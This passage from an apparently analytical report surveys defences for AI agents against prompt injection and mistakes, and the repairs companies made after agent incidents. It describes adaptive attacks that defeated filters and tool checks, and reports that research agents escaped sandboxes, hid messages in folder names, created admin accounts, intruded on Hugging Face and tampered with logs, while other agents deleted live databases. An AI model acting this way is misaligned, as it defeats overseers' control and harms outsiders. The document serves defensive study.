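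These figures are only roughly comparable, because each kind of defence was tested in a different set of replications. The researchers also chose the defences already knowing what had gone wrong. The results therefore show how well the defences prevent a known incident from recurring, and they would probably work less well against unfamiliar hazards.

Many other studies use AgentDojo, a benchmark released in 2024. It has 97 harmless tasks in office work, Slack, banking and travel, and 35 goals that an attacker tries to achieve by planting instructions in what the agent reads. Researchers measure the share of attacks that succeed and the share of tasks the agent completes, with and without an attack. AgentDojo tests only prompt injection, so a good score is no evidence that a defence prevents accidents.

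### Text given to the model

The simplest defences change the prompt. Spotlighting marks or encodes untrusted text so that the model can recognise where it came from, and sandwiching repeats the user's request after that text.

In the defended sessions run by Wang and colleagues, instructions and labels worked well for some models and poorly for others. GPT-5.6-luna caused no harm in 39 sessions, but Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm in 11 of 39 (28%) and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 10 of 39 (26%). Without a defence, their rates across all replications were similar, at 31% and 33% respectively. Under adaptive attack, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each caused harm in all three of their sessions and the other three models caused none, but three sessions per model is very little evidence.

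Published defences mostly failed in larger tests against determined attackers. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) summarises work by Nasr and colleagues on twelve defences, most of which had originally been reported to allow almost no successful attacks. Attackers who could adapt succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve, and more than 95% against spotlighting and sandwiching. Prompt changes like these block no tools, so they probably reduce task completion only slightly, but an operator cannot rely on them to stop a harmful action. The hazard warnings that Wang and colleagues tested have the same limit.

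### Filters on input

Input filters are usually small classifiers or second language models that screen each tool output before the agent's model reads it.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, compared ten defences under AgentDojo's fixed attack and under attacks that a program improved over six rounds. The program could see only whether each attempt had worked. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model, the success rates against three filters were:

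| Filter | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |

Without any defence, 52.4% of the adaptive attacks succeeded, so even the weakest of these filters stopped some. But a buyer who saw only PIGuard's score on the fixed attack would expect complete protection.

Filters can also make an agent much less useful. PIGuard and ProtectAI reduced the share of harmless tasks completed by a quarter to a half on every model, because they removed text the agent needed. The mail assistant has to read that a delivery has moved to three o'clock, but a filter designed to remove requests might delete that sentence.

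Ma and colleagues found that protection depended heavily on how precisely the user had described the task. Some requests specified everything, such as a new postal address to enter, while others left the action to outside text, such as a request to do everything on an online to-do list. Under adaptive attack, PIGuard let through 17.3% of attacks on fully specified tasks and 54.2% on tasks that left the action to outside text. When the user has asked the agent to follow a document, a hostile entry can look like any other item in it, so a filter has little to detect.

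### Trained resistance

Model developers can also train a model to ignore instructions in untrusted text, which reduces successful attacks but does not make them impossible. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's published figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, under adaptive testing in coding tasks. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

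If attempts are independent, the formula 1 − (1 − p)^n predicts that the chance of at least one successful attack is 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The measured rate rose more slowly, presumably because some tasks were much harder to attack than others. But a 63% chance of a successful attack is still far too high if the agent can do something irreversible.

Training methods are improving. *SecPO* (2026) compares an earlier method, Meta-SecAlign, with training that includes attacks designed against the model as it learns. On a small Llama model, the newer training reduced the success rate of one adaptive attack from 89.1% to 12.3% and of another from 95.1% to 7.0%. The training included neither attack, and the model remained as useful on ordinary tasks. Such training is worthwhile, but attacks still succeed too often for it to replace a limit on the agent's authority.

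Some current models resist AgentDojo's fixed attacks almost completely. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) recorded no successful attacks in 949 attempts on GPT-5.5 with no added defence. They warn against reading this as general resistance, because a large public competition had produced successful attacks on every leading model tested.

### Tool-layer checks

Tool-layer checks examine the agent's calls, not the text that led to them, so they can stop mistakes as well as attacks. With these checks, harm occurred in 2% to 5% of sessions in the fixed versions of the replications and in 10% to 43% with adaptive variants, depending on the model.

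The adaptive variants mostly kept the same action but changed its form. One check blocked the paths in a site's robots.txt file, which lists where automated visitors should not go. The variant put the data at an unlisted path, and GPT-5.6-luna fetched it in all three sessions. Another check searched outgoing messages for account balances, but not their attachments. Microsoft's list of approved image domains had failed against EchoLeak for a similar reason.

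Checks tied to the exact content or effect of an action are harder to avoid this way. In the replication of a tool that changed after approval, for example, tying approval to a hash of the tool's description prevented all the harm. Similarly, a credential without permission to delete a database blocks the deletion however the agent words its command. Wang and colleagues group scoped credentials with lists of forbidden paths, so the 28% in the table probably understates the protection of a good credential.

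Progent, a system that checks each tool call against written privilege rules, has been tested more than most defences. Its developers reported that it reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. When Narisetty and colleagues repeated the test with a small open model, the rate fell from 25.8% to 4.2%. Their adaptive attack did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time, but it was a single handwritten template. In a tougher test by Ma and colleagues, 7.7% of attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded despite Progent, still far fewer than against the filters. Progent reduced the share of tasks completed by at most seven percentage points.

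Kodathala built a gateway called aiAuthZ, which runs on a separate machine. It checks a cryptographic signature on each user message to verify who sent it, then applies rules on recipients, file paths, web addresses and the number of calls. The agent has no credentials for that machine and cannot rewrite the rules. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the gateway blocked all seven tool calls that served an attacker, whereas spotlighting let two injections succeed. The gateway also blocked one legitimate payment to a new recipient. The test was small, and Kodathala was evaluating his own system.

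A request passes user verification even if a stranger's email misled the mail assistant into making it, because it still comes from the real user's session. The gateway can then block only what the rules forbid that user to do. Kodathala also acknowledges that a series of permitted calls can add up to an unwanted result.

In the sessions where Wang and colleagues recorded completion, GPT-5.6-luna finished 57 of 120 tasks (48%) with tool-layer checks and 94 of 234 (40%) without a defence. The tasks differed, so the higher rate does not show that the checks made the agent more capable, but there is no sign that they greatly reduced the completion rate.

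### User confirmation

In the defended replications with user confirmation, a program simulated the user and approved only actions the task called for. Each of the five models ran 27 sessions, and none caused harm.

This result shows what confirmation could achieve with an ideal user. The simulated user never got tired, always knew what the task required and never clicked "always allow". Alexey Grigorev, by contrast, read his agent's plan and thought it sounded logical before the agent deleted the DataTalks.Club platform. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) warn in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. Wang and colleagues did not test an adaptive attack on confirmation, such as one that makes a harmful request look routine.

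The cost varied between models:

| Model | Tasks finished, no defence | Tasks finished, with confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 94 of 234 (40%) | 7 of 27 (26%) |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 143 of 250 (57%) | 17 of 27 (63%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 154 of 234 (66%) | 21 of 27 (78%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 120 of 234 (51%) | 21 of 27 (78%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 134 of 234 (57%) | 22 of 27 (81%) |

Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.6-luna either waited at the confirmation step or needed an action that the user refused. Its result does not show that confirmation generally makes agents less useful, because the other four models finished a larger share of tasks with confirmation, though again on a different mix of tasks. The table also omits the user's time, which may be the main drawback for a company that bought an agent to save labour.

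### Patterns that restrict the whole agent

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues take a different approach, asking what kinds of agent could be safe even if the model inside remains vulnerable. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They describe six designs that follow it to different degrees:

| Pattern | How it restricts the agent | What hostile text can still do |
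|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list and never sees the results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside data | Change the content of a planned call |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and returns, for example, only yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
| Dual LLM | One model plans without seeing outside text, and another reads it without tools | Change a value that the plan uses |
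| Code then execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the outside data | Change a value that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the step taken before removal |

Suppose a company wants an agent to find this month's invoices and email them to its accountants. An ordinary agent reads every file in one conversation, so instructions in a malicious file could make it send other documents to an attacker. With map-reduce, a separate model call examines each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can still be mistaken for an invoice and included, but it cannot affect what happens to the other files.

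These restrictions also limit the tasks an agent can do. An action selector suits a customer-service bot that points people to their last order or the password page, but it could not investigate an unfamiliar complaint. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current language models, and recommend building agents for narrower jobs.

### How CaMeL works

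CaMeL, which researchers including a team at Google DeepMind published in 2025, combines the code-then-execute pattern with data-flow tracking. For the delivery task, in which the mail assistant looks for the supplier's reply and updates the calendar, it would work like this:

1. A privileged model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, but no mail. It writes a short Python program that finds the supplier's newest message, extracts the delivery time and creates a calendar entry.
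2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the message. The privileged model never sees the text.
3. The program passes the message to a quarantined model, which has no tools. This model returns one value, three o'clock on Thursday.
4. The interpreter labels that value with its source and with who may read it. Anything the program computes from the value inherits the labels.
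5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with a security policy. The policy might allow a time from an email in a calendar entry but forbid sending private data to an address that came from an email.

If the supplier's message contains a hidden instruction to send out the last ten invoices, no invoices go out, because the program has no step that sends mail. The message can still give a false time, which would make the calendar entry wrong.

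Fixing an agent's plan in advance and tracking its data stop different attacks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, examined the 144 task-attack combinations in AgentDojo's banking section. In 97 of them, the attack requires a tool call that an ordinary plan for the task would not include, so fixing the plan is usually enough. In the other 47, the plan already includes a call the attack can use, such as a payment, and detecting whether an attacker supplied the recipient requires checking the data.

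### CaMeL's results and costs

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no attack within CaMeL's stated scope succeeded. CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens as the undefended agent. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) calls CaMeL's task performance comparable to an undefended agent's, and these figures support that description.

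Later tests found a larger drop in completed tasks. Garby and colleagues reran the banking tasks three times each with two newer models. Without its security policies, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs with one model and 34 of 48 with the other. With the policies on, it completed 18 of 48 with each, and all the attacks in the finished runs failed, whereas a few had succeeded without the policies. The estimates are imprecise because there were only 16 different tasks and many of the attacked runs did not finish. But Ma and colleagues also found that CaMeL gave the best protection overall and reduced task completion the most on four of their five models.

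Many of the lost tasks need a decision that nobody can make in advance. An ordinary agent that opens a file and finds an unexpected problem can choose another tool, but CaMeL can follow only the branches that the privileged model wrote before seeing the file. Peters-Gill and colleagues identify this limit as the main reason tasks failed. In some of their runs, one agent that could not find data for the requested dates returned data for nearby dates instead, and the program that had called it continued with the wrong data.

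More capable models plan better. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on industrial maintenance tasks and found that it lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest. They ran it without security policies, so the drop with policies would probably be larger.

### What CaMeL cannot express

CaMeL cannot check whether information is true. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill by following the instructions in a file, and the attacker replaces the file's contents. The payment is part of the plan, and the user told the agent to rely on the file. A policy can forbid all payments that depend on a file, but this also blocks genuine bill payments made this way. Garby and colleagues note that CaMeL's developers and three other teams ran into cases that their tracking could not resolve.

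Some requests defeat the separation altogether. When a user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, the privileged model wrote a program that could call whichever tool the file named. Without a security policy, an attacker could take control of the agent through the contents of that file.

Policies also apply to one call at a time. *CaMeLoT* (2026) points out that they cannot naturally express requirements on a whole run, especially requirements that something must eventually happen. For example, an operator might want every hotel reservation to end in a confirmation or a cancellation, but a check at the time of booking cannot guarantee that.

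CaMeL's tracking has gaps. For example, a program might set a variable to "not rich" only if a customer's balance is below some threshold. If the balance is above it, the program skips that line and CaMeL does not mark the variable as secret, although its unchanged value reveals something about the balance. Garby and colleagues also found that the program surrounding the interpreter retries failed runs without tracking what each failure reveals, so an attacker could in principle extract a secret one bit at a time. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to Python, whose flexible features make information flow hard to verify.

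CaMeL would probably not have prevented the data loss in the Replit replication, because running tests is a normal part of a repair and no hostile data was involved. Preventing it would have required a rule about the live database, which an ordinary credential can enforce more simply than CaMeL.

### Systems that followed CaMeL

Several 2026 projects try to reduce these drawbacks or close these gaps. Garby and colleagues wrote a small programming language in which every value carries a label, and checked the proof of its security properties by computer. Their agent, Randori, first tries out its program in a simulated environment where all responses are trustworthy, then runs it on real data. Before it sees any of that data, it can approve a specific use of untrusted information, such as paying the amount in a named file.

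With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 36 of 48 banking runs, twice as many as CaMeL with policies on. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded, both in the test where the payment file was replaced. When the researchers removed the ability to approve such uses in advance, completion with another model fell from 75% to 62.5%. So some of Randori's usefulness comes from exceptions that an attacker might exploit.

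ROPE accepts a sensitive argument, such as a payment's recipient, only if it can trace the value back to the user. In Ma and colleagues' tests, at most 11% of attacks succeeded on any type of task, and ROPE reduced task completion by no more than seven percentage points. Ma also led ROPE's development, so an independent test would be useful.

Small models struggle more with such restrictions. *CapLite* (2026) describes a system designed for small models. If the agent has merely read a value, a component called the mediator stops that value from filling an argument that carries authority. The full system completed only about a quarter of harmless tasks. Removing the mediator raised completion by 5.6 percentage points but let 106 of 7,432 attacks succeed.

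*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the method to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The privileged model writes the whole plan, including loops and alternatives, before it sees any screenshots. A quarantined model then describes the screen. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that untrusted data can still influence which of the prepared alternatives the program follows.

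They also found that protection can disappear when several protected agents work together. In their example, three agents all used CaMeL. One read job applications from a database, a coordinator summarised them, and a third sent the summary to a colleague. The first two treated an instruction hidden in the database as data, but the coordinator then put the summary containing it into its request to the third agent. That agent treated the request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an attacker.

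Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data between agents separately, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In a version of AgentDojo with several agents, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and zero with multi-CaMeL. In the maintenance tasks, multi-CaMeL performed 3.2 percentage points worse than ordinary CaMeL. The attacks were AgentDojo's fixed ones, so the adaptive tests by Ma and colleagues are stronger evidence, although their attacker did not know which defence the agent used.

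### Which defences fit a running agent

An operator can change a prompt or place a filter in front of an agent within a day, and can switch to a newer model that is better trained to resist attacks, but none of these measures changes the agent's authority.

Some limits on authority are also easy to add. Narisetty and colleagues compared seven systems that enforce security outside the model. Two of them, Progent and FORGE, work with an unmodified agent because they check its tool calls from outside, and a third is partly compatible with unmodified agents. The other four, including CaMeL, require developers to rebuild the agent or adopt a new planner. CaMeL replaces the program around the model but leaves the model itself unchanged, which is why *Operationalizing CaMeL* can still present it as suitable for companies that cannot retrain a model. Peters-Gill and colleagues also had to document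 the format of every tool's output, because the privileged model has to write code for data it has not seen.

Enforced confirmation, like a tool-layer check, sits between the model's request and the tool. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* describes guidance from the SANS Institute and AWS for companies whose agents are already running or in development. The most important recommendation in the guidance is to refuse every tool call that no rule explicitly permits.

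Tool-layer checks can therefore add effective security to a finished agent, contrary to the strongest form of the design argument. A weaker form still holds, because data-flow tracking, which resisted adaptive attacks best, usually requires rebuilding the agent.

A late check has to cover every route to the action. Kodathala tested his gateway with two agent programs that had built-in tools for running commands, editing files and opening web pages. The model used those tools to perform the sensitive action and never contacted the gateway. The operator had to disable the built-in tools before the gateway could protect anything.

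## What was repaired after release, and what was not

Companies responded to most of the best-known agent failures with some kind of repair. The times below run from the incident, or from the report of the flaw, to the repair.

| Company | Main change | Time taken | Kind of repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Separate development and live databases | Rollout began about two days after the deletion became public | Architecture |
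| Railway | 48-hour delay on deletions through its API | At most a week | Architecture |
| Amazon | Peer review for access to production systems | At most about two months | Authority, if software enforces the review |
| Microsoft | Fix for EchoLeak on its own servers | Nearly five months | Unclear |
| Salesforce | Block on output to untrusted web addresses | At most about two months | Architecture |
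| OpenAI, first repair | Blocked routes, removed shared credential | About two days, but it failed on 8 July | Authority |
| OpenAI, second repair | Stricter isolation and more monitoring | One day to more than a month | Architecture and added layer |
| Anthropic | Stricter isolation, a blocking classifier, less web access | Same day to about eleven weeks | Architecture, authority and added layer |

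### Repairs to products

Lemkin posted about the loss of SaaStr's database on Friday 18 July 2025. That Sunday, Replit's chief executive wrote that the company had started rolling out automatic separation of development and production databases, as quoted in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes the feature as a beta that gives developers a separate test database by default.

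According to Replit's documentation, programs find their database through a setting called `DATABASE_URL`, which points to the development database in the agent's sessions and to the live one in the published application. An agent that runs a destructive command through this setting therefore damages only test data, whatever its reason for running the command. Separating the databases does not enforce a code freeze, since the agent can still edit the program. The documentation also covers a "legacy" development database, so some older projects may work differently.

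Railway (2026) announced on 1 May, a week after the PocketOS deletion, that a request to delete a volume through its API would now take effect only after 48 hours. Abdelwahab reports that the company also delayed the deletion of backups. These changes did not restrict what an agent could do with the same token, but they gave the customer two days to cancel a volume deletion.

Abdelwahab writes that the problem "can't happen moving forward", which is reasonable for deleted volumes but not for everything an account-wide token allows. For example, an agent that can log in to a database may be able to empty its tables without deleting the volume. Railway's documentation also describes a command for deleting files from a volume that does not run if an AI agent calls it. This protects the files only if the command detects that the caller is an agent and the agent has no other way to delete them.

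Amazon's repair is harder to assess. In its 20 February 2026 statement on the Kiro incident (the date is TechTarget's), Amazon said it had added "numerous safeguards", including mandatory peer review for production access. The Stack noted that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer. If the access system withholds a credential until a second person approves, the review follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of separation of privilege. If the review is only a rule for staff, an engineer with a misconfigured role could skip it.

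Amazon later tightened its rules for its retail systems too. According to a Financial Times report relayed on the blog of Tessl, a software company, internal documents described a "trend of incidents" in those systems that involved AI-assisted changes. Junior and mid-level engineers now need a senior engineer's approval before they put such code into production. These incidents involved the online store rather than AWS, so they do not show that the earlier review failed. Adding approval late also takes up senior engineers' time, because they have to read the code.

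EchoLeak took the longest of the product repairs. According to TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent*, Microsoft first tried to block the attack's pathways in the affected applications. This failed because the AI behaved unpredictably and there were so many possible routes. Engineers had a fix ready by April 2025, but it was delayed when they found more vulnerabilities in May. Adir Gruss of Aim Security, which reported the flaw, said the total time was on the "very high side".

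Microsoft gave little public detail about the final fix, so it is unclear whether the fix changed Copilot's access to data or only improved the filters. SecurityWeek reports that customers did not have to do anything to receive it, an advantage of hosted products over installed ones such as postmark-mcp.

Salesforce told Infosecurity Magazine that its patches for ForcedLeak stop Agentforce from sending output to untrusted web addresses. The Hacker News reported that the company had also recovered the expired domain. Both repairs close the route by which data left, but the public form still has to accept text from strangers, so the model may still follow a hidden instruction. The protection depends on Salesforce keeping control of every address on its trusted list.

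### Repairs by OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's first attempt to contain its agents failed within days. The agents had been reaching the internet and leaving each other messages through Artifactory, an internal service that supplies software packages. On 5 July 2026, OpenAI took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. By the next day it had removed a shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable paths and restricted the requests that agents could make. It resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

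On 8 July, the agents got online again by making another part of Artifactory send requests for them. They also rebuilt their message board by writing messages in folder names instead of files. OpenAI had already reduced the agents' authority, so their return is evidence against architectural repairs made after release, as well as against filters. The company had closed the routes it knew about, but the agents could still reach a service with its own internet connection.

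In a second, more extensive repair that began on 20 July, OpenAI blocked the test and required stricter sandboxes for research workloads. It initially denied those workloads all outbound network access and eventually removed Artifactory from their environment. Responders also disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

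Removing those accounts would not have been enough, because on 19 July agents in a separate run had regained administrator access with key material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's cache. OpenAI also began rebuilding the whole compromised cluster of machines.

The other main change was to monitoring. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI now requires automated checks of the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes while working, in every test or reinforcement learning run that uses tools. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the intrusion into Hugging Face. But the company had already used what it learned from investigating that intrusion to improve its monitoring methods, and a new kind of misbehaviour could be harder to recognise.

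Monitoring is also too slow for some kinds of harm. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes, and they are expected to pause the activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within another 30. An hour's delay would have been acceptable at Hugging Face, where the intrusion lasted for days, but the PocketOS agent deleted a volume in nine seconds.

OpenAI also tested its research model with the prompt and surrounding program that customers get. The model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some cases, which suggests that such additions can change behaviour a great deal. But according to Wang and colleagues, OpenAI had run tens of thousands of agents in the July tests, and at that scale even rare behaviour has many chances to occur.

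Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it found suspicious transcripts. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, the company conceded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It has since moved high-risk tests to more strongly isolated environments. It has also added a classifier that looks for escape attempts. When the classifier detects one, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Unlike OpenAI's alerts, this can stop a single harmful action if the classifier recognises it.

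Anthropic also asked outside testers to check before each test that the environment is sealed and the task is solvable. Prompts should now instruct the model not to access the internet, whereas the old ones wrongly stated that it had no access. The model may not follow this instruction, so checking that the environment is sealed matters more.

In April, Anthropic had started a company-wide effort to strengthen security that included blocking outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default. It acknowledges that this work missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, all four intrusions that Anthropic found in its own records occurred in tests built by the same outside partner.

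The August measures focused on high-risk tests, but the false tip to the Philadelphia police had come from an ordinary web task. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic removed live web access from its internal evaluations in October. Without that access, a model under test cannot submit a form to a real website, even if no rule forbids it.

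### Repair through newer models

Replacing an agent's model doesn't change the agent's authority, but it may make the agent less likely to misuse it. Wang and colleagues tested five current models against twelve public injection exploits and found harm in only 2 of 180 sessions. Older or weaker models, by contrast, repeated some mistakes that none of the five made. For example, the small model Llama-3.1-8B repeated the wallet agent's $441,000 transfer.

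The low rate on the twelve exploits partly reflects gaps in the replications. The researchers reran eight of them after changes such as restoring the product's automatic image loading, which the report had left out. GPT-4.1-mini, an older model, then reproduced five of the eight. The five current models each reproduced between zero and four, so some current models still followed known attacks.

The attacks were also old, and a model that refuses them may still follow attacks that are worded differently. Memory of the specific incidents probably doesn't mainly explain the low rate, because three models shown the opening of a replication could name the right incident in only 12 of 108 cases.

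Claude Sonnet 5.5 also improved in areas other than injection. It avoided harm in five replications that at least four of the earlier models had failed, including the one with empty photo placeholders, but it still caused harm in others. An operator who upgrades the model will probably have fewer incidents, but still needs to prevent it from accessing the live database.

### Harm that later work could not reverse

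The data lost in the best-known deletions could be recovered only because copies already existed. Without those copies, Railway's new 48-hour delay and Replit's separate databases would have come too late. Even with the data restored, the car rental firms had spent a Saturday without their bookings. These cases may have ended better than most, since Lemkin and Crane had both publicized their problems.

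Secrecy is harder to restore. OpenAI's agents downloaded four private code repositories from Hugging Face, and once a copy of a repository spreads, nobody can make it secret again. OpenAI began removing files that the agents had stored in a public account on another company's platform. The agents had also passed results through public paste sites, where anyone can post text. Taking a page down keeps more people from reading it but does not show who had already copied it.

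Leaked credentials are easier to deal with. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI had found. But the owner has to know which credentials leaked, and replacing them does not recover data taken while they still worked.

According to Anthropic, the registry's security systems removed a malicious package that Claude had published during a test. That stopped new installations, but the companies that had already run the package still had to find out what its code had done.

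Investigators can answer that question only if the logs are good enough. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, and only after the tests had finished. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs or message logs to hide cheating. A business that keeps fewer logs may find no evidence of stolen data because it did not record what the agent sent. Improving the logs after an incident will not recover conversations that the business never stored.

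Outsiders bore some of the harm before anyone intervened. On 26 May, OpenAI's agents, using other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials, created a repository and set up a web application to relay their traffic. OpenAI did not shut off its research agents' internet access until almost eight weeks later. It says it has no evidence that the May activity was connected to the July intrusion.

Anthropic notified every government agency affected by the incidents it disclosed in October, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). A notice lets an organisation check its systems and delete a false record, but staff still have to spend time doing so.

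### The cost of withdrawing access

Removing a permission can break software that relies on it. For example, Abdelwahab explains that automated deployment programs had relied on Railway's API to carry out their requests if they presented a valid token. Refusing all deletions from such programs would have stopped the PocketOS agent, but it would also have blocked scripts that customers use to clean up old volumes.

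The delay avoided most of this problem, because scripts can still send the same request. Railway also kept its account-wide tokens and said it would make their reach clearer. It offers agents a newer MCP server with short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, but this protects a customer only if the agent uses it. The PocketOS agent had bypassed Railway's safer interfaces by sending its request to an older one. As long as the old interface accepts powerful tokens, an agent that finds such a token can do the same.

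A new Replit project can start with separate databases for test and customer records, but an existing one may have both mixed together. To separate them, somebody has to decide which data is live and move it without interrupting the application. This may be why Replit's documentation still describes a legacy arrangement.

Withdrawing a service is disruptive when it is central to the work, as OpenAI's case shows. Research workloads used Artifactory to install software. OpenAI repaired it in early July and put it back into use, and later removed it, a safer but more disruptive step. The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety* reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on new models for two weeks, and that its largest planned run was still on hold afterwards. OpenAI estimates that the added monitoring increases the computing power needed to run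 the monitored models by roughly 20% (Virtualization Review, 2026).

Anthropic's effort in the spring also took substantial resources. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. Most teams had met their targets by early summer. A large AI company can manage this, but a small business that has built its service around an agent may not be able to pause for weeks. It is more likely to accept a narrow fix that keeps everything working.

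### Judging the claim by these repairs

Safety can be added after deployment if that means changing an agent's authority or its surroundings. Replit and Railway each removed the condition that had made a specific disaster possible within days, without replacing the model. The best evidence against this is OpenAI's failed repair, because the same kind of harm resumed after a late reduction in authority. That failure also suggests what such a repair needs, since closing individual routes through the service that connected the agents to the internet was not enough, and OpenAI had to remove the service. The new isolation is only months old, so it is too early to tell whether it will hold.

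The claim that safety cannot be added after deployment has more support if it refers to putting a layer around an unchanged agent. Microsoft's attempt to block EchoLeak's pathways failed, and the best results for monitoring come from rerunning an incident whose course was already known. But OpenAI's hundredfold reduction is too large to dismiss, and Anthropic's classifier can block a tool call that a prompt could only discourage, so added layers are worth having where some failures are tolerable.

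The claim that safety cannot be added after deployment is strongest if adding safety means undoing harm. People recovered data where a copy had survived, and they replaced stolen credentials to cut off access. Otherwise, the later work protected future customers but did not help those already harmed.

Replit and Railway could have made their repairs before launch, because the repairs used familiar methods. The Hugging Face intrusion depended partly on unknown flaws, as Grossman would expect, but the agents would have had much less to exploit if the test environment had not included a shared service connected to the internet.

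## Security as a design requirement: official guidance and a worked example

Government agencies and security groups now publish lists of protections like those Replit and Railway added late, so that companies can build them in before launch. Most of these lists are voluntary, and a company still has to turn their principles into requirements it can test.

### The Five Eyes guidance

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced the release of *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote it with CISA, the NSA and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The five countries belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance.

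The agencies sort the risks into five groups. Privilege risks come from stolen credentials and from agents with more access than their tasks need. In one example, a procurement agent has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and an attacker who takes over a minor tool uses that access to change contracts and approve payments. Design and configuration risks include unvetted components and poor separation between agents. Behaviour risks come from agents that pursue a goal in a way nobody intended, such as one that turns off security updates because restarts would reduce uptime. Structural risks arise when an error in one agent or tool spreads to others that trust its output. Accountability risks arise when several agents contribute to a wrong payment and the logs do not show which one caused it.

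The agencies illustrate design risks with a support agent that sorts customers' requests and looks up their accounts. The company adds another firm's scheduling tool without properly reviewing its privileges, and the system sets the tool's permissions only once, at start-up. An attacker later takes over the tool. Because the agent still relies on those permissions, the attacker can use account functions that should have required a new check each time. The attacker then reaches neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

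The agencies recommend that a central service check identity and permission at every request. If an administrator withdraws a tool's permission, this check blocks the tool's next call, whereas a check made only at start-up would not block the tool until the system restarts. Checking every request does not reveal whether an attacker has taken over a tool that still has permission, so the permission must also be narrow.

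| Stage | Main audience | Examples of recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Developers | Separate identity for each agent, points where a person can intervene |
| Development | Developers and vendors | Tests in a sandbox, approved list of tools and versions, a way to return to an earlier version |
| Deployment | Vendors and operators | Access that grows in phases, isolation, stopping to ask a person when uncertain |
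| Operation | Vendors and operators | Monitoring, approval of high-impact actions, permission check at every request |

Giving each agent a separate identity means issuing it its own cryptographic keys and listing it in a register of approved agents. An operator can then cut off one agent without disturbing the others, and can tell from the logs whether an action was taken by an agent or by the employee it works for. In the procurement example, the attacker's payments looked legitimate in the logs because they came from a trusted agent.

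The agencies suggest deploying an agent in stages, starting with little access and autonomy, then using continuous evaluation to decide whether to expand or reduce them. They also want operators to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. A person should approve actions where a mistake would be serious, such as deleting critical records, and the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

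The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this rules out an agent that issues refunds, since it reads personal data and moves money. But the advice on approving high-impact actions would be unnecessary if agents never took any. ASD (2026) restated the guidance on 24 July, after the Hugging Face intrusion, and recommended starting with lower-risk uses before expanding an agent's privileges. That recommendation is easier to apply, because a company can reduce the risk of a task by limiting what the agent can do.

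The guidance supports designing security in, but assumes that operators will keep changing their agents, such as by reducing access after a failure or patching problems they find in the logs. Its main weakness is that it lists injection filters alongside hard limits on access without ranking the two. Ma and colleagues found that filters let through more adaptive attacks than checks on tool calls did, so a company with a small budget should start with the access limits.

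### OWASP's ten risks

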